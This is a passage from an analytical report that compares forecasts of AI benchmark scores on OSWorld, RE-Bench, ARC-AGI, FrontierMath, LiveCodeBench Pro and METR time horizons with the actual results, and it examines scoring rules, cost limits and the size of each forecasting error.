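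To keep scores comparable, the team mostly changed the scripts rather than the tasks. But Epoch AI found that the July release had affected most task instructions, and that the team had since changed another 10%. When a correction makes an impossible task possible, scores rise without any improvement in AI. About 10% of tasks also use live data from the internet, so their difficulty can change when the websites change. In one task, the AI has to find a cheap hotel on TripAdvisor, and a change to the site's page structure could make the task unsolvable.

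Traders on Manifold found two systems with scores on both versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 26–28% on the original to almost 36% on the revised test. OpenAI's computer-use agent fell from between 32.6% and 36% to about 31%. Two systems that moved in opposite directions aren't enough to tell whether the test became easier, or by how much.

Eli Lifland, who decided how the survey's questions resolved, first told traders that the answer should be the best estimate of a score on the original test. He was also willing to cancel the market if no good estimate was possible. By then XLANG Lab had made the revised test the default on its leaderboard, and the organisers eventually accepted scores on that version.

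The organisers' final figure of 72.6%, raised from 66.3%, matches a score that Simular (2025), a maker of computer-using agents, announced on 16 December. Two months earlier, AGI, Inc. had claimed a higher score of 76.26% in *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025), but the organisers didn't use it.

The median forecast of 60% looks more or less accurate depending on which result is used, as the table shows. The first row subtracts 9 points from the final result, roughly how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose on the revised test.

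| Result used | Score | Forecast error | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final result, minus 9 points for an easier test | 63.6% | −3.6 points | 0.91 |
| First resolution | 66.3% | −6.3 points | 0.85 |
| Final resolution | 72.6% | −12.6 points | 0.74 |
| AGI, Inc.'s claim | 76.3% | −16.3 points | 0.69 |

The forecast is too low in every row, so respondents probably underestimated progress on OSWorld. The size of the error is much less certain, and in the first row it is small enough for the forecast to count as good.

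Another doubt is whether Simular's score met the organisers' cost rule, which required an AI to cost no more than a human doing the same work. Simular's method has several agents attempt a task and then chooses the best attempt. It chooses without seeing the official score, so this isn't pass@k, as one trader on Manifold argued. A human paid $30 an hour would cost $1 for a two-minute task. If Simular's agent made ten attempts of up to 100 steps each, as the trader's comment suggests, each attempt could cost no more than 10 cents on average. The organisers accepted the score, but a stricter reading of the rule might have led to a lower one.

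Simular's agent scored 72.6%, less than one task above the students' 72.36%, and Simular announced that it had outperformed humans. The students had taken the original test, but XLANG Lab was still using their score as its estimate of human performance after the revision. With the revision's clearer instructions and more lenient scripts, the students might have scored higher too.

#### Scores in 2026

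By 7 August 2026 the best score was 90.2%, achieved by Intelligence-Indeed Agent, according to Yutori. Epoch AI had found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, so there may be little room left for improvement. A forecaster who expected AI scores to level off at the human score of 72% would have been wrong within a year.

XLANG Lab has since released a harder test, OSWorld 2.0, with 108 tasks. According to Epoch AI, skilled humans take a median of about 1.6 hours per task, almost 50 times as long as on the original. The new test's main measure counts a task as complete only if the AI passes every checkpoint.

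### RE-Bench

Two of the seven RE-Bench problems ask the AI to make a program run faster, three to reduce a model's error, and two to raise a success rate. METR, which created the test, needed a common scale for these different measures. In its simplest form, the normalised score is

(s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

where s is the AI's result, s₀ is the result of the starting code and s₁ is the result of an expert's reference solution. Suppose the starting code produces an error of 5, the expert gets it down to 3 and the AI gets it down to 2.6. The AI has achieved a reduction of 2.4 against the expert's 2, so it scores 1.2. The final score is the average over the problems.

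Human scores depend heavily on time. In two hours, the median expert scored 0.05 and an expert at the 90th percentile scored 0.20. With eight hours, these scores rose to 0.66 and 1.22. At the end of 2024, the best AI score was 0.61, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best result from 128 half-hour attempts at each problem. This cost about $1,300, compared with about $1,500 for an expert's eight hours. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 0.60 with 16 two-hour attempts, for about $600.

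The survey accepted the best of many attempts on RE-Bench because the human experts could also see their scores as they worked, as stated in the rules of Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7*.

#### Forecasts above the estimated maximum

Respondents who predicted 1.2 or more tended to argue that laboratories would optimise for this kind of task and that reasoning models were well suited to it. They also pointed out that an AI gets quick feedback on each change it makes. Those who predicted between 0.9 and 1.2 relied more on past rates of improvement, though Epoch AI couldn't always tell which data they had used. Those who predicted less than 0.9 gave little explanation, and one called the forecast a naive guess.

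Some forecasts were higher than the estimated maximum, which averages 1.82 across the seven problems. The survey's background material listed the maximum for each problem. The lowest was 1.25, and the two highest were 2.51 and 2.53. Epoch AI suspects that people who forecast more than the average maximum hadn't considered it.

Their forecasts may still have been achievable, because the ceilings were estimates of what a human could do in a week. Binksmith and colleagues put the maximum with unlimited time at around 2.0, though they were less sure of that figure. A forecast of 1.9 was very optimistic for the end of 2025, but only forecasts well above 2 conflicted with everything in the survey's material.

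The unequal ceilings also make the average hard to interpret. An AI that reached the two highest ceilings, but made only half of the expert's improvement on the other five problems, would score (2.53 + 2.51 + 5 × 0.5) / 7, or about 1.08. This is almost exactly the survey's median forecast, and it would look like expert performance even though the AI did much worse than the expert on most of the problems.

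#### What the 1.13 covers

The result comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which leaves out two problems that require internet access. In one, the AI trains the language model GPT-2 to answer questions, and in the other it builds software that helps a model solve programming problems in Rust.

On each of the other five problems, Gemini 3 Pro had a total of 32 hours, split into 16 two-hour attempts. Google DeepMind ran 24 attempts, repeatedly drew samples of 16 and took the best score in each sample. It used the average instead for a problem about predicting how models improve with size, because the AI can't see its score there and so couldn't pick its best attempt. Most of the progress came from that problem and one about speeding up a training program. Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as much on these two as the Gemini 2.5 models did, and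 about the same as they did on the other three.

The two missing problems could have changed the result. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.13 on the other five. If it had averaged 0.5 on the missing two, its score over all seven would have been 0.95, below the survey's median of 1.1, while an average of 1.5 would have raised the score to 1.24. The median would have been exactly right if the average on the missing problems had been about 1.03. The baseline of 0.61 covers all seven problems, so the measured gain of 0.52 compares scores on different sets of problems.

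The question was also about the best score by any AI, and an untested model such as Claude Opus 4.5 might have beaten Gemini 3 Pro. A moderate improvement would have changed the verdict. A result of 1.27 would have lowered the gain ratio from 0.94 to 0.74, the same as on OSWorld.

Testing only one of the leading models may have made the best score look too low but could not have made it look too high, while the missing problems could have shifted it either way. On balance, respondents are somewhat more likely to have underestimated the best possible score than to have overestimated it. The evidence is much weaker than on Cybench, where forecasts were probably still off by ten points even after correcting the baseline.

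The score is also a poor guide to how much AI research a model can do. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13, far above the median expert's eight-hour score, yet Google DeepMind judged the result substantially below its alert threshold for a model that could automate AI research. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench problems are unusually tidy, with clear feedback and few tasks running in parallel. Real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

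Forecasters had few published scores to guide them during 2025. In May, Binksmith and colleagues could offer only an approximate score for OpenAI's o4-mini on five problems, which they had read off a graph. Forecasts on Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7* (2024) became less accurate after revision. The median was 0.12 too high in February, and the latest figure, 0.933 among 16 people, is 0.20 too low.

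## ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam: forecasts outside the main surveys

Neither the AI 2025 survey nor the resolved questions from the 2022 tournament covered ARC-AGI or Humanity's Last Exam. Forecasts for these two tests come from small groups on open platforms and from people who posted predictions online. OpenAI's o3 reached 85% on ARC-AGI many months before forecasters expected an AI to do so. The winners of the test's prize contests, however, scored lower than forecasters expected, partly because the contests strictly limit how much computing power an AI may use.

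### The puzzles and their three versions

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, then a grid whose partner is missing. In a simple puzzle, the first grid of each pair has green outlines on a black background, some closed and some with a gap. The second grid is the same, but with every closed outline filled in yellow. The solver must work out this rule and draw the missing grid. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong, but the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* allow two attempts per grid.

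The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the test, released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, with harder puzzles in the same format. In March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal.

| Version | Human performance | AI scores near the start | Best score by 20 November 2026 |
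|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 64% for an average crowd worker | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% on average; at least two people solved every puzzle | Under 5% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | People can solve every game | Under 1% | 100% |

The final column comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports an average of 60% on ARC-AGI-2, which is for ordinary members of the public. ARC Prize found that they spent about 2.3 minutes on each task.

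Prize entries face much stricter limits than other systems. They must run without internet access, and winners must publish their code. In 2025 they could spend only about $0.42 per puzzle, according to Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?* Commercial models can't meet these conditions, so ARC Prize lists their scores separately. The public leaderboard's limit for o3 in 2024 was $10,000 per run.

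### When an AI would reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. The Metaculus question *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* resolved to the date of the announcement. Its four forecasters had a median of 8 July 2026, about eighteen months too late, and their lower quartile, June 2025, was also too late.

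A second question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024), opened in October 2024 and drew 12 forecasters. Their median date was 7 August 2025, with a lower quartile in February. If they forecast before the o3 announcement, their median was more than seven months too late.

By contrast, Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* resolved "no" for 1 January 2025. The market used 400 public puzzles and had a cost limit of roughly $10,000, which the o3 run that passed 85% far exceeded. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) puts that run's cost at $760,000 and its score at 91.5%. A cheaper run scored 82.8%, nine puzzles short of 85%.

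The cheaper run may not have met the cost limit. ARC Prize lists its cost as $66,772, or about $600 per million tokens. At the $80 per million tokens that ARC Prize uses for o3's other runs, it would have cost about $8,900. If o3 had solved nine more puzzles, the market's resolution would have depended on which price its creator accepted.

Less than six weeks before the o3 announcement, another group, 45 forecasters on Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2024), gave a 94% chance that the winner of that year's contest would score between 55% and 70%. The winner scored between 40% and 55%, a range to which they had given a 2% chance. Open-source systems had levelled off near 53%, so the forecast was probably only a few points too high, but it was still a serious error because the group was so confident.

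Forecasters underestimated what a laboratory could do with a new kind of model and a huge budget, and slightly overestimated what contestants could do on cheap hardware. Looking at only one of these questions would give the wrong impression of ARC-AGI forecasts as a whole.

### ARC-AGI-2 scores at the end of 2025

Two groups forecast the winning score in the 2025 ARC Prize contest. On Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025*, the median forecast among 29 traders was about 37% around September. On Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025), the median among 17 forecasters was about 27% when the question closed in early November. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered and the best score was 24%.

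Both medians were too high, though Good Judgment Open's was close. The gain ratio for the Manifold forecast is between 1.5 and 1.7, depending on whether the baseline is 0% or 5%. Good Judgment Open's forecasters had up to two more months of contest results, so their smaller error doesn't show that they were better at forecasting.

Commercial systems did considerably better than the contest winner. In early December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% and a system from the company Poetiq at 54%. Poetiq's software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% by making the model repeatedly check and improve its answers. The table shows how large the errors would have been if the two questions had covered these systems.

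| System | Score | Cost per puzzle | Manifold's 37% | Good Judgment Open's 27% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winner | 24.0% | $0.20 | 13 points too high | 3 points too high |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | 1 point too low | 11 points too low |
| Poetiq's system | 54% | About $30 | 17 points too low | 27 points too low |

Only the first row is a fair test of the forecasters, because they were predicting the prize-winning score. But some traders may have had commercial models in mind. In the comments on Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?*, one trader asked whether the limits on cost and closed models applied, and others weren't sure. Another wrote that a linked market had risen above 50% in anticipation of GPT-5, a commercial model that couldn't have won the prize. On the prize-score market, the chance of a winning score of at least 50% was 38%, probably early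 on, and had fallen to 16% by about September. The market resolved "no" on 5 December.

On the day OpenAI announced o3, Chollet said that ARC-AGI-2 might reduce the model's score to under 30%, even with a lot of computing power. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 3% on its medium setting and failed to answer most of the puzzles on its high setting. This result fits Chollet's prediction but is an imperfect test of it, because the released version was not the one that had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

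Some of the progress may come from familiarity with the format. ARC Prize's prompts present each grid as numbers and don't mention colours, but Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour for each number in its reasoning. ARC Prize concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training, but couldn't tell how much this had helped. OpenAI had also trained the original o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. Forecasters who expected low scores because the puzzles require adapting to something new may have underestimated how much practice on similar puzzles would help.

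### The Grand Prize and the change of version

ARC Prize offered a Grand Prize for an open-source system that scored 85% within the contest's limits. Days before the o3 announcement, Manifold's market *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* stood at 49%, with 202 traders. By about September 2025, the market on this original version of the prize had fallen to 9%, and nobody won a Grand Prize that year.

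When ARC Prize moved the contest to ARC-AGI-2, it removed the main reason to build an efficient open-source system for ARC-AGI-1. AI had not become worse at the older puzzles, and ARC Prize had already found that many low-compute contest entries combined could score 81% on them. Traders who had expected steady progress may have been right about it and still lost their bets.

Expectations for the end of 2026 fell too. On one Manifold market, the probability that someone would claim the Grand Prize by then dropped from 63% before ARC-AGI-2 came out to 24% afterwards. The harder test probably explains most of the drop, though other news may have contributed. In June 2026, a similar Manifold market, *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?*, stood at 45%.

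ARC Prize released the results on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and three other teams passed 85%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes this as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Traders had given what happened only a 45% chance, but a single event can't show that this was a bad forecast.

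The rules could have made the outcome ambiguous. Because 2026 was the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest, ARC Prize had decided to give the Grand Prize to the top score even if it was below 85%. If the best score had been 60%, someone would have won the prize without meeting the condition traders had in mind.

Contest entries had improved from 24% to 91% in a year. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one highly ranked system, which used an open-source language model compressed to run on four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. Several copies of the model wrote and tested small programs for each puzzle, and another process checked their answers. The system scored 87% on the public leaderboard. Claude Fable 5 had scored 89% by 9 June, so if the question had counted commercial models, the top score would have passed 85% at least half a year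 before the prize results came out.

### ARC-AGI-3 scores in 2026

Every leading model scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. GPT-5.6 had reached 7.8% by 9 July, and GPT-6 reached 99.95% on 2 September. Part of this rise came from a change in the software that connects the model to the games.

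ARC Prize's standard software lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The alternative, a "provider adapter", also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6's score in July by turning on these two functions, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

| Model | Standard software | Provider adapter |
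|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score with the standard software, 81.2%. The best prize entry scored 72.6%. A hypothetical forecast in March that the best score would be 75% by December would be 25 points too low, 6 points too low or 2 points too high, depending on which result counted.

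A cost limit can also exclude a lower score while allowing a higher one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the standard software, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for about $48,000 on its medium setting and 62.7% for about $26,000 on its highest, so a $30,000 limit would have excluded only the lower score. Thinking longer about each move let the model finish the games in fewer moves, which saved money overall. With o3 in 2024, a higher score had cost far more.

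### Humanity's Last Exam and the weight of small samples

The clearest dated forecast for Humanity's Last Exam comes from one person, posting as @chatgpt21, who predicted a score of 75% by the end of 2025. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* quotes this forecast and marks it as false, because the high score was Gemini 3 Pro's 37.2%. Measured from o1's 8% at launch, the predicted gain was 2.3 times the actual gain. That ratio would be larger if other models had already raised the baseline when the prediction was made.

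An error of 38 points is larger than the error of any group forecast for 2025 in the AI 2025 survey or on Metaculus, but one person's error is weak evidence of how accurate forecasters are in general. Taylor also warns that people who make notable short-term predictions about AI are more likely to expect impressive results.

The ARC-AGI forecasts come from more people, but still far fewer than the roughly 350 who answered each benchmark question in the AI 2025 survey. If individual forecasts of a score were independent and had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the group median would be about 1 point with 350 people, 4.5 points with 17 and 8 points with 4. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because people on these platforms can see one another's forecasts.

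Market prices can be even less informative when few people trade. Manifold's market *In what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?* had an expected date of November 2031, almost five years too late, but only two people had traded on it. Six of its eight periods had a probability of exactly 10%, which suggests that nobody had thought about them separately.

Good Judgment Open's forecasters missed the ARC-AGI-2 score by 3 points, but they could revise their forecasts until the contest ended, so the small error doesn't show that people had become good at predicting scores a year ahead. The eighteen-month error on ARC-AGI-1 is large enough to suggest that forecasters underestimated AI progress, but only four people contributed to that forecast, and its middle half ran from June 2025 to March 2028.

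## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute selected several hundred experts and surveys them about once a month, and it plans to continue for at least three years. By contrast, most forecasts of ARC-AGI scores came from a few dozen people who happened to use a forecasting website. The panel's median forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were too low. Before the survey on time horizons closed, AI had nearly reached the panel's forecast for the end of 2026.

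### Members, pay and scoring

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of its first three surveys. Of these, 119 work on AI policy, 76 work in the AI industry, 76 are computer scientists and 68 are economists. The experts have 12 years of experience on average, whereas only about 15% of respondents to the AI 2025 survey had more than five years. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions.

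About 7% of the people on the institute's lists of potential experts took part, so those who did could easily have unusual views. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 28% of the experts who answered the first survey but 14% of the group the institute had set out to represent. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 8% of those who answered and 18% of the intended group. The institute weights the answers to correct for these differences, which barely changed the results. But weighting can only correct for traits the institute recorded, and it didn't record how closely each person follows new models.

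Each survey has five or six questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 per survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90. Panelists with inside information can skip a question.

Panelists usually forecast a score by giving their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and accurate forecasts earn prizes. For percentile q, forecast x and result y, the penalty is

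q(y − x) if the result is above the forecast, and (1 − q)(x − y) if it is below.

At the 25th percentile, the penalty is 0.75 for a forecast that is one point too high and 0.25 for one that is a point too low. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected penalty by giving the value that they think the result has a 25% chance of falling below. For yes-or-no questions, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

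The institute once asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, then reported the answer as the probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes this mistake. Questions about test scores avoid it because they are resolved using published results.

### FrontierMath

In the first survey, in summer 2025, panelists forecast the best score on Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath. The survey gave them a baseline of 19%, the score Epoch AI had measured for OpenAI's o4-mini.

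| Deadline | Experts' median | Middle half of experts | Public's median | Middle half of the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 27–38% | 27% | 22–35% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 41–70% | 38% | 28–50% |
| End of 2030 | 75% | 60–90% | 50% | 35–70% |

The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. The experts' median was about 10 points too low, with a gain ratio of 0.55, and the public's was about 14 points too low, with a ratio of 0.37. Superforecasters gave similar forecasts to the experts. More than three-quarters of the experts gave median forecasts below the result.

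The experts' ranges were better than their medians. Their typical range, from a 25th percentile of 23.3% to a 75th percentile of 41.3%, just included the actual result of 40.7%. An expert who gave that range and a median of 31% would have a total penalty of about 9.4 (0.25 × 17.4 + 0.5 × 9.7 + 0.25 × 0.6). A member of the public who gave that group's typical 25th percentile (20%), median (27%) and 75th percentile (35%) would have a penalty of 16.3.

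The AI 2025 survey's median of 40% was much closer, even though its respondents had answered at least five months earlier. The panel expected about the same pace of progress as the AI 2025 respondents who answered after the o3 announcement. Those respondents expected a rise of a little over two points a month, and their median was too high. The panel's experts expected 12 points in five or six months, and their median was too low. The 19% baseline was almost the same as Epoch AI's score for o3, so the record score had stayed nearly flat until the summer. It then more than doubled by December. Forecasters who assumed a steady pace could therefore be too high or too low, depending on when they answered.

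The higher text limit that Epoch AI introduced in November 2025 may also explain some of the panel's error. If it added 4 points to the year-end record, as it did to GPT-5's score, the experts' forecast would have been only about 6 points too low for the set-up they were shown.

Panelists with low forecasts argued that the right kind of training data was scarce, or that the fastest progress was over. One mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics. Panelists with high forecasts pointed out that reasoning models were new, and one thought that o3 or o4-mini might already score well over 30% with much more computing power.

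#### Saturation by 2030

The median expert did not expect FrontierMath to be saturated by 2030. Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of experts did, meaning that their median forecast was a score of at least 90%. That figure is a share of experts, not a probability of saturation. If every expert had a median of 85% but gave a 40% chance of a score above 90%, the reported share would be zero. The typical expert's 75th percentile for 2030 was 93%, which implies a somewhat more than one in four chance of saturation.

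Scores have since risen much faster than the longer-range forecasts implied. The public's median forecast for the end of 2027 was 38%, which AI passed two years early. In 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50%, the public's median forecast for 2030. GPT-5.2's 67% on the corrected test is well above the experts' forecast for the end of 2027.

The corrected scores may not count, though. The institute wrote its rules before anyone knew how many problems were faulty. Under those rules, if Epoch AI changes the test, the institute will commission a run on the problems as they stood in April 2025. If that isn't possible, it will settle the answer with at least three outside experts. On the original problems, a model that solved all the ones Epoch AI left unchanged, but didn't match the official answers to the faulty ones, would score only 57%. The experts' forecast of 75% could then look far too high in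 2030, even if AI could solve every sound problem. If the decision goes to the outside experts, they could avoid this by using the corrected version.

### LiveCodeBench Pro

The fourth survey ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025 and covered the Hard tier of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming-contest problems on which every model had scored zero when the benchmark launched. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, reaching the median forecast for 2030 about five years early.

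The superforecasters disagreed widely about the 2030 score, and a quarter of them expected at least 60%. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, while the survey was still open, so late respondents were partly forecasting the score of an existing model.

A reader objected in a comment on the institute's post that the score came from only 15 problems, so each is worth almost 7 points. When the institute asked the question, the four leading models had each solved one problem (6.7%), but together they had solved three (20%). GPT-5.2 solved five (33%). By the reader's count, it added only two problems to those AI models could already solve, a much smaller advance than a jump from 6.7% to 33% suggests.

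The objection is a good reason not to read the score as a fivefold improvement in ability, but it does less to defend the forecast, which was about the best score of a single model. A forecast of 14% is about two problems out of 15. GPT-5.2 could have failed two of the five problems it solved and still scored 20%. If a model had a 14% chance of solving each problem independently, it would solve five or more of the 15 only about 5% of the time.

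The rules also favour a high result. The site regularly adds new problems, and the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more even if models do worse on later sets. Forecasters therefore have to allow for a model's luckiest score as well as its typical one. If a model solves a fifth of such problems on average and is tested on four new sets of 15, it has about a 51% chance of scoring 33% or more on at least one set.

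From a baseline of 6.7%, the experts' gain ratio for 2026 is at most 0.28, a clear underprediction. The result is weaker evidence about the 2030 forecast, because a model that solves five of 15 problems once may not solve a third of a larger set.

### Tasks that AI completes 80% of the time

In the eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success, meaning the length of task that an AI completes four times out of five. It is shorter than the 50% horizon, and how much shorter depends on how quickly the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. In METR's formula, where β measures that fall,

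t₈₀ = t₅₀ × 2^(−1.39/β)

because the logarithm of 0.8/0.2 is 1.39. If β were 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

The baseline was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' 3.5 and the public's 3, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's forecast and 1.05 doublings from the baseline, compared with the 1.18 the median expert expected by the end of the year. Because METR's plot ended with a model from that month, 3 hours 6 minutes remains the most reliable value to compare with these forecasts.

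The experts and superforecasters had in effect extended the old trend. If the horizon doubles every seven months, as Kwa and colleagues found for the 50% horizon, 1.5 hours in April becomes 3.4 hours by the end of December. But the 1.5-hour figure was already out of date in late April. Anthropic had published results for Mythos Preview two weeks before the survey opened, though METR hadn't yet measured the model's horizon. Starting from 3.1 hours in May, the same doubling time gives almost 7 hours by the end of the year.

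Panelists also forecast when an AI would reach 80% success on tasks of 8 hours or more. The table compares those dates with the same group's forecast for 2026. In the last column, each date is taken to mean the end of the year.

| Group | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for 8 hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 3.2 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 1.7 years |
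| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 7.8 years |

All three groups expected the horizon to at least double in the last eight months of 2026 and then grow much more slowly. The medians may come from different people, so possibly no single panelist held both views. One could also reasonably expect some delay in measurement, because METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. But the institute gave panelists no reason to expect a slowdown this sharp, and in the summer of 2025 one panelist had argued that METR's trend would put tasks lasting weeks or months within AI's reach by 2030. If the trend continues from May's value, the horizon will reach 8 hours in early 2027.

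### The Millennium Prize Problems

The second survey, which opened on 18 August 2025, asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem" by each of three dates. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each one. Grigori Perelman had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, before the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public responded to the survey.

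| Deadline | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Top tenth of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | 44.5% or more |
| 31 December 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 65.4% or more |
| 31 December 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | 95% or more |

Superforecasters and the public gave similar probabilities. In November 2026, about 14 months after the survey closed, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six problems then still open.

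The proof came early in the first period. If the median expert thought a solution was equally likely at any time before the end of 2027, they gave only about a 5% chance of one by November 2026. The proof is evidence for the much higher probabilities that a minority of experts gave, but one event can't show that the experts were badly calibrated.

The experts' forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are close to what the historical rate implies, and only their forecast for 2040 is much higher. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year. At that rate, the chance of another is about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. Some panelists with low forecasts argued from this record. But it describes mathematicians working mostly without AI, so using it for the near future assumes that AI would bring little change for five years.

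Many panelists with high forecasts relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company was close to solving one of the problems. Reports later identified it as the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. One panelist thought the Riemann hypothesis was especially well suited to AI-supported exploration. A mathematician on the panel wrote that AI could apply known techniques but seemed unable to do creative work of this kind. Others doubted that scores on FrontierMath or at the Mathematical Olympiad were much evidence of how AI would do on problems that can take up a whole career. This doubt was sensible in 2025, but the Riemann hypothesis was resolved within about two months of FrontierMath's Tier 4 becoming saturated.

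#### How the question resolves

The question resolves as "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that AI found a solution, or that people found one and testify to substantial help from AI. A published proof alone isn't enough. Help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

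The prize rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and the award, and for the Poincaré conjecture the gap was more than seven. Some panelists gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 for this reason alone. But the question requires only a report that a solution exists, which the Clay Mathematics Institute could make without awarding the prize. The penalty for the median expert's 10% forecast for 2027 will be (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81, if the institute reports a solution before the end of that year, but 0.1², or 0.01, if it reports the same solution in 2029.

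### Differences between the groups and changes over time

Experts mostly expected more progress than the public did. Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups on 68 forecasts from the first three surveys for which a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. The public expected less progress on 71% of them and more on 21%, and there was no significant difference on the rest. The experts' higher forecasts on FrontierMath were also more accurate. The public's median forecast for the time horizon was the lowest, and AI passed that forecast within weeks.

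The forecasts of experts and superforecasters are much harder to tell apart. The two groups gave similar answers on FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize Problems, and their time-horizon forecasts for 2026 differed by six minutes. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had clearly expected less from AI than the experts did, but by 2026 they predicted an earlier date for 8-hour tasks.

The panel's ratings of AI's long-term importance have also risen. In the first and eighth surveys, panelists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose by only 0.07. New members can't explain these changes, because the averages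 compare the same people. The changes don't show that panelists have corrected their short-term forecasts, because the question has no checkable answer. The institute plans to repeat its benchmark questions in the panel's second year, which will be a better test.

In the fifth survey, published in February 2026, superforecasters also gave a median date of 2028 for AI to beat them on ForecastBench, the institute's test comparing AI systems with people at forecasting real events. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to calling this forecast bullish and argues that the institute's summary left out important nuance. Good Judgment is the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in how people read the result.

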